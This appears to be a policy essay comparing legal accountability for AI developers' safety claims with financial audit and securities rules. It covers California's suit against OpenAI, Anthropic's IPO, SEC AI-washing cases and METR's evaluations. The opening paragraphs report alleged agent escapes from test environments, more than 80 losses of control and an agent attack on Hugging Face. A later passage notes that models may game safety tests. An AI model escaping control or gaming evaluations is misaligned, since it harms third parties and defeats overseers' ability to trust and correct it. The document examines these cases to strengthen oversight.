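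The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and test environments secure enough to keep models from breaking out. But the state alleges that OpenAI removed protections while training and testing its models, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The attack allegedly lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

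The complaint also says that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents. If the two figures describe the same kind of event, the public knew about less than a quarter of them. But the figures may not be comparable, because a developer could count an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website as a loss of control without thinking it worth publishing. The state says it can't determine whether they are, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders.

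The case rests on two legal claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition claim concerns misreporting, and the state doesn't need to show that OpenAI intended to deceive. Public nuisance is an old legal idea that covers conduct, such as pollution, that interferes with the rights of a whole community. A court can order the defendant to stop the nuisance and pay to clean it up. California counties and cities used this claim against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. Applied to AI, it would let a court change how OpenAI tests its models, even if the company said nothing false.

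The California Attorney General's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), says the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. The complaint's title page cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. That doesn't rule out an SB 53 argument, because the unfair competition law also covers practices that break other laws.

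OpenAI has said that it intentionally left safeguards off during the test that led to the attack. According to the complaint, it has also said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Its best defense may be the exact wording of its promises, because its safety framework required safeguards during development only for the most dangerous models. A judge would have to decide whether an ordinary reader of all of OpenAI's assurances would have understood that limit. If the state wins on this point, other developers will have to consider the overall impression their statements give, as well as whether each sentence is true.

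### What changes when a developer sells shares

Google's parent company and Meta have been listed in the US for many years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed there in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on November 19. OpenAI had not sold shares to the public by then. The BBC called Anthropic the first purely AI-focused company to offer shares publicly, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). This is true only in the US, because the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January.

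A private developer can still commit securities fraud, because it sells shares to venture capitalists and other investors. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of the shopping app Nate of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing the purchases by hand, and that the true automation rate was effectively zero.

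Going public adds strict liability for the registration statement. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, described a plan to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The company ultimately raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share. If the document contained a material falsehood, investors who bought in the offering could in theory claim up to the full amount, about 81,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

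The law also limits each investor's claim by counting only losses below the offer price, which was $83. CBS News reported that the shares opened at $111.50. Someone who bought at that price and later sold at $70 would have lost $41.50 a share but could recover at most $13. Settlements are usually far smaller than the maximum.

The chief executive, the finance chief and most of the directors have to sign a registration statement, and each of them can also be sued over it personally. The underwriters, 22 in Anthropic's case, can be sued too. They all have a defense if they investigated reasonably, which gives them a reason to ask for evidence. Nobody has a comparable reason to ask for evidence behind a risk report.

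Some of Anthropic's safety statements now appear in both its investor filings and its risk reports. On November 2, the company told investors that it might soon meet its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, as Rijo noted. On November 10, five days after METR criticized the August risk report, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The dates alone can't show whether METR's criticism, legal caution or new information caused the November 10 change. But the filing had to be accurate when the shares went on sale, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle the question by then, while it had no such deadline for correcting the risk report.

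Securities law is a limited tool for policing safety claims. If a developer exaggerates its safeguards and the share price doesn't fall when the truth comes out, its investors have nothing to recover. Somebody harmed by the model can't use these rules. Under SB 53, by contrast, a fall in share value doesn't count as damage.

Warnings in a filing can also be accurate without being candid. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO* that Anthropic's filing includes a warning that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was downplaying the danger "quite a lot" and trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. A court is unlikely to settle such a disagreement, because it is about emphasis.

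Anthropic's executives probably won't have to sign a Sarbanes-Oxley certification until the company files its first annual report, in early 2027. The certifications will cover a risk report only if the company repeats the report's contents in an SEC filing. Under the SEC's usual timetable, management would first assess the company's financial controls a year after the first annual report. The third-quarter figures in the share-sale documents were unaudited, as is normal for interim accounts.

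### The SEC's AI-washing cases

The SEC's best-known cases about AI concern simpler exaggerations than those that worry safety researchers. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had misled clients about their use of AI. Delphia had claimed to feed its clients' data into a system that predicted which companies would do well, but the SEC found that Delphia had not done this.

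In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company that had been listed on Nasdaq. Presto had claimed that its AI took drive-through orders without human help, but the SEC found that the vast majority of orders needed a person. Presto paid no fine, partly because of its poor finances.

In all of these cases, including Nate, the company was accused of claiming an ability it lacked. An investigator can check this by asking to see the software or counting the workers. None of the cases involved a leading AI developer, a benchmark score or a safety claim. Developers can learn from them not to invent a product, but can learn little about how selectively they may report a real product's results.

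### Is METR's work at Anthropic like an audit?

METR's access to Anthropic is the closest thing in AI to a financial audit, and its terms changed considerably during 2026. Anthropic could veto publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, published on October 20, and could redact anything in it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. But under those terms, readers of a favorable review can't know whether an unfavorable one would have been published.

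On October 15, Anthropic had already announced better terms for later work. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members get company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis.

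A developer can still redact non-public information, as Anthropic could in METR's study of how fast AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted information and whether the findings depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team worked for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees, but didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

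| | Financial auditor of a listed company | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The board's audit committee | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The company | METR's donors |
| What it can see | Whatever it needs to support its opinion | Much internal data, without unrestricted access |
| What it checks against | Detailed accounting and auditing standards | Its own judgment, and the company's framework |
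| Who controls publication | The auditor writes the opinion, and the company has to file it | METR, but Anthropic can redact evidence |
| Who checks the checker | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Nobody with legal authority |

METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than an auditor, which is paid by its clients. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. But it does use large amounts of free computing credit from AI companies, which would be costly to lose. It also risks losing access if it upsets a developer, and it couldn't do this work without that access.

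METR has been willing to upset Anthropic anyway. In May, it concluded that part of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a small staff survey whose questions weren't precise enough. Anthropic then gave METR more access. The SEC wouldn't accept a listed company's accounts if its auditor reached a similar conclusion about them, but Anthropic was free to carry on as before.

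Anthropic's other evaluators are less clearly independent. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. One of these other evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, has had a partnership with Anthropic since 2025 to sell services built on Claude. Congress restricted auditors' consulting work because of a similar worry about independence.

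An audit opinion is only a few pages long and the auditor's evidence stays confidential, so secrecy alone doesn't make METR's work weaker than an audit. Investors accept the opinion because they know which standards the auditor applied and that an inspector may check its files. Readers of a redacted safety review have neither assurance, so the missing evidence matters more.

### Proposals for compulsory audits and signatures

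In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill from the senator who later wrote SB 53. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year and to send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance signed by a chief technology officer or someone more senior. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. A draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement before passing the bill.

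Some developers have since voluntarily promised something similar. Anthropic says that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge lets each company decide whom to invite and what to show them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that it will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow down development only if the whole industry does. By Gao and Zhang's argument about controls, we would expect a company to behave this way when a safeguard mostly benefits others, which is a reason to make the safeguard compulsory.

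The most serious objection is that there is not yet anything to audit. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't make structured, standardized safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on safety tests only because its training taught it to game them. Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and would rather see the evidence made public so that people can argue about it. This isn't a self-interested argument, since Cotra's employer, METR, would presumably become more influential if audits were compulsory.

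Requiring audits too early could make misreporting harder to notice. If the law required an auditor to certify that a model was "safe" before people agreed how to measure safety, developers would look for an auditor with a lenient definition. Readers might then trust the certificate more than they would have trusted the developer.

Evaluators are also in short supply. METR's website lists 25 technical staff. If four large developers each took six of them, as Anthropic has, one person would be left for everything else. New firms would enter the market if the law created demand, but some would probably be weak, like the small audit firms that left the market after 2002 when inspections began. Each new evaluator with deep access could also leak a developer's methods or have them stolen.

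Requiring executives to sign safety statements would be quicker to introduce. But as in finance, executives who swear only to what they know may prefer not to learn about risks. Vague statements are also a problem, because an executive who signs one saying that risk is "very low" could defend almost any outcome as an honest judgment.

Cotra's objection is much weaker, though, for plain facts about what a company did. An executive could certify which version of a model the staff tested, how many of their tests the report omitted, and whether the safeguards described to customers were switched on. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons failed to run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. A yearly duty to certify where the filters were running would have given somebody a reason to check, and they could have done so without agreeing on how dangerous the model was. Similarly,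 a signed list of every test run would expose a chart that showed only selected benchmark results.

This would leave the largest judgments about risk uncertified, perhaps for years. But accounting also began with what companies could count, and auditors still don't certify that a business will survive.

| Financial safeguard | Nearest equivalent for AI developers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and finance chief certify each report | Safety documents published in the company's name | No named person is responsible for their accuracy |
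| Management assesses internal controls every year | SB 53's duty to describe internal governance and follow the safety framework | Nobody has to test whether the controls work |
| Independent audit | Voluntary evaluators, such as METR at Anthropic | The developer chooses them and can redact evidence, and there are no agreed standards |
| Inspection of auditors | None | Nobody with legal authority checks the evaluators' work |
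| A regulator reviews filings and asks questions | The EU's Commission, and New York's planned office | Both are new, and neither has a track record |
| Strict liability for share-sale documents | SB 53's ban on misleading statements | A cap of $1 million per violation, a good-faith exemption, and no right for victims to sue under it |
| Investors can sue over fraud | Consumer-protection suits | Private claimants must usually show that they lost money, and few people buy a product because of its risk report |
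| Rewards for informants | SB 53's protection against retaliation | No payment, and the special protection covers only staff who manage these risks |
| Restatement of false accounts | SB 53's duty to publish and justify changes to a safety framework | No duty to correct a system card, a risk report or a benchmark score |
| Executives repay bonuses after misconduct | None | Executives can keep what they earned from an exaggerated safety claim |
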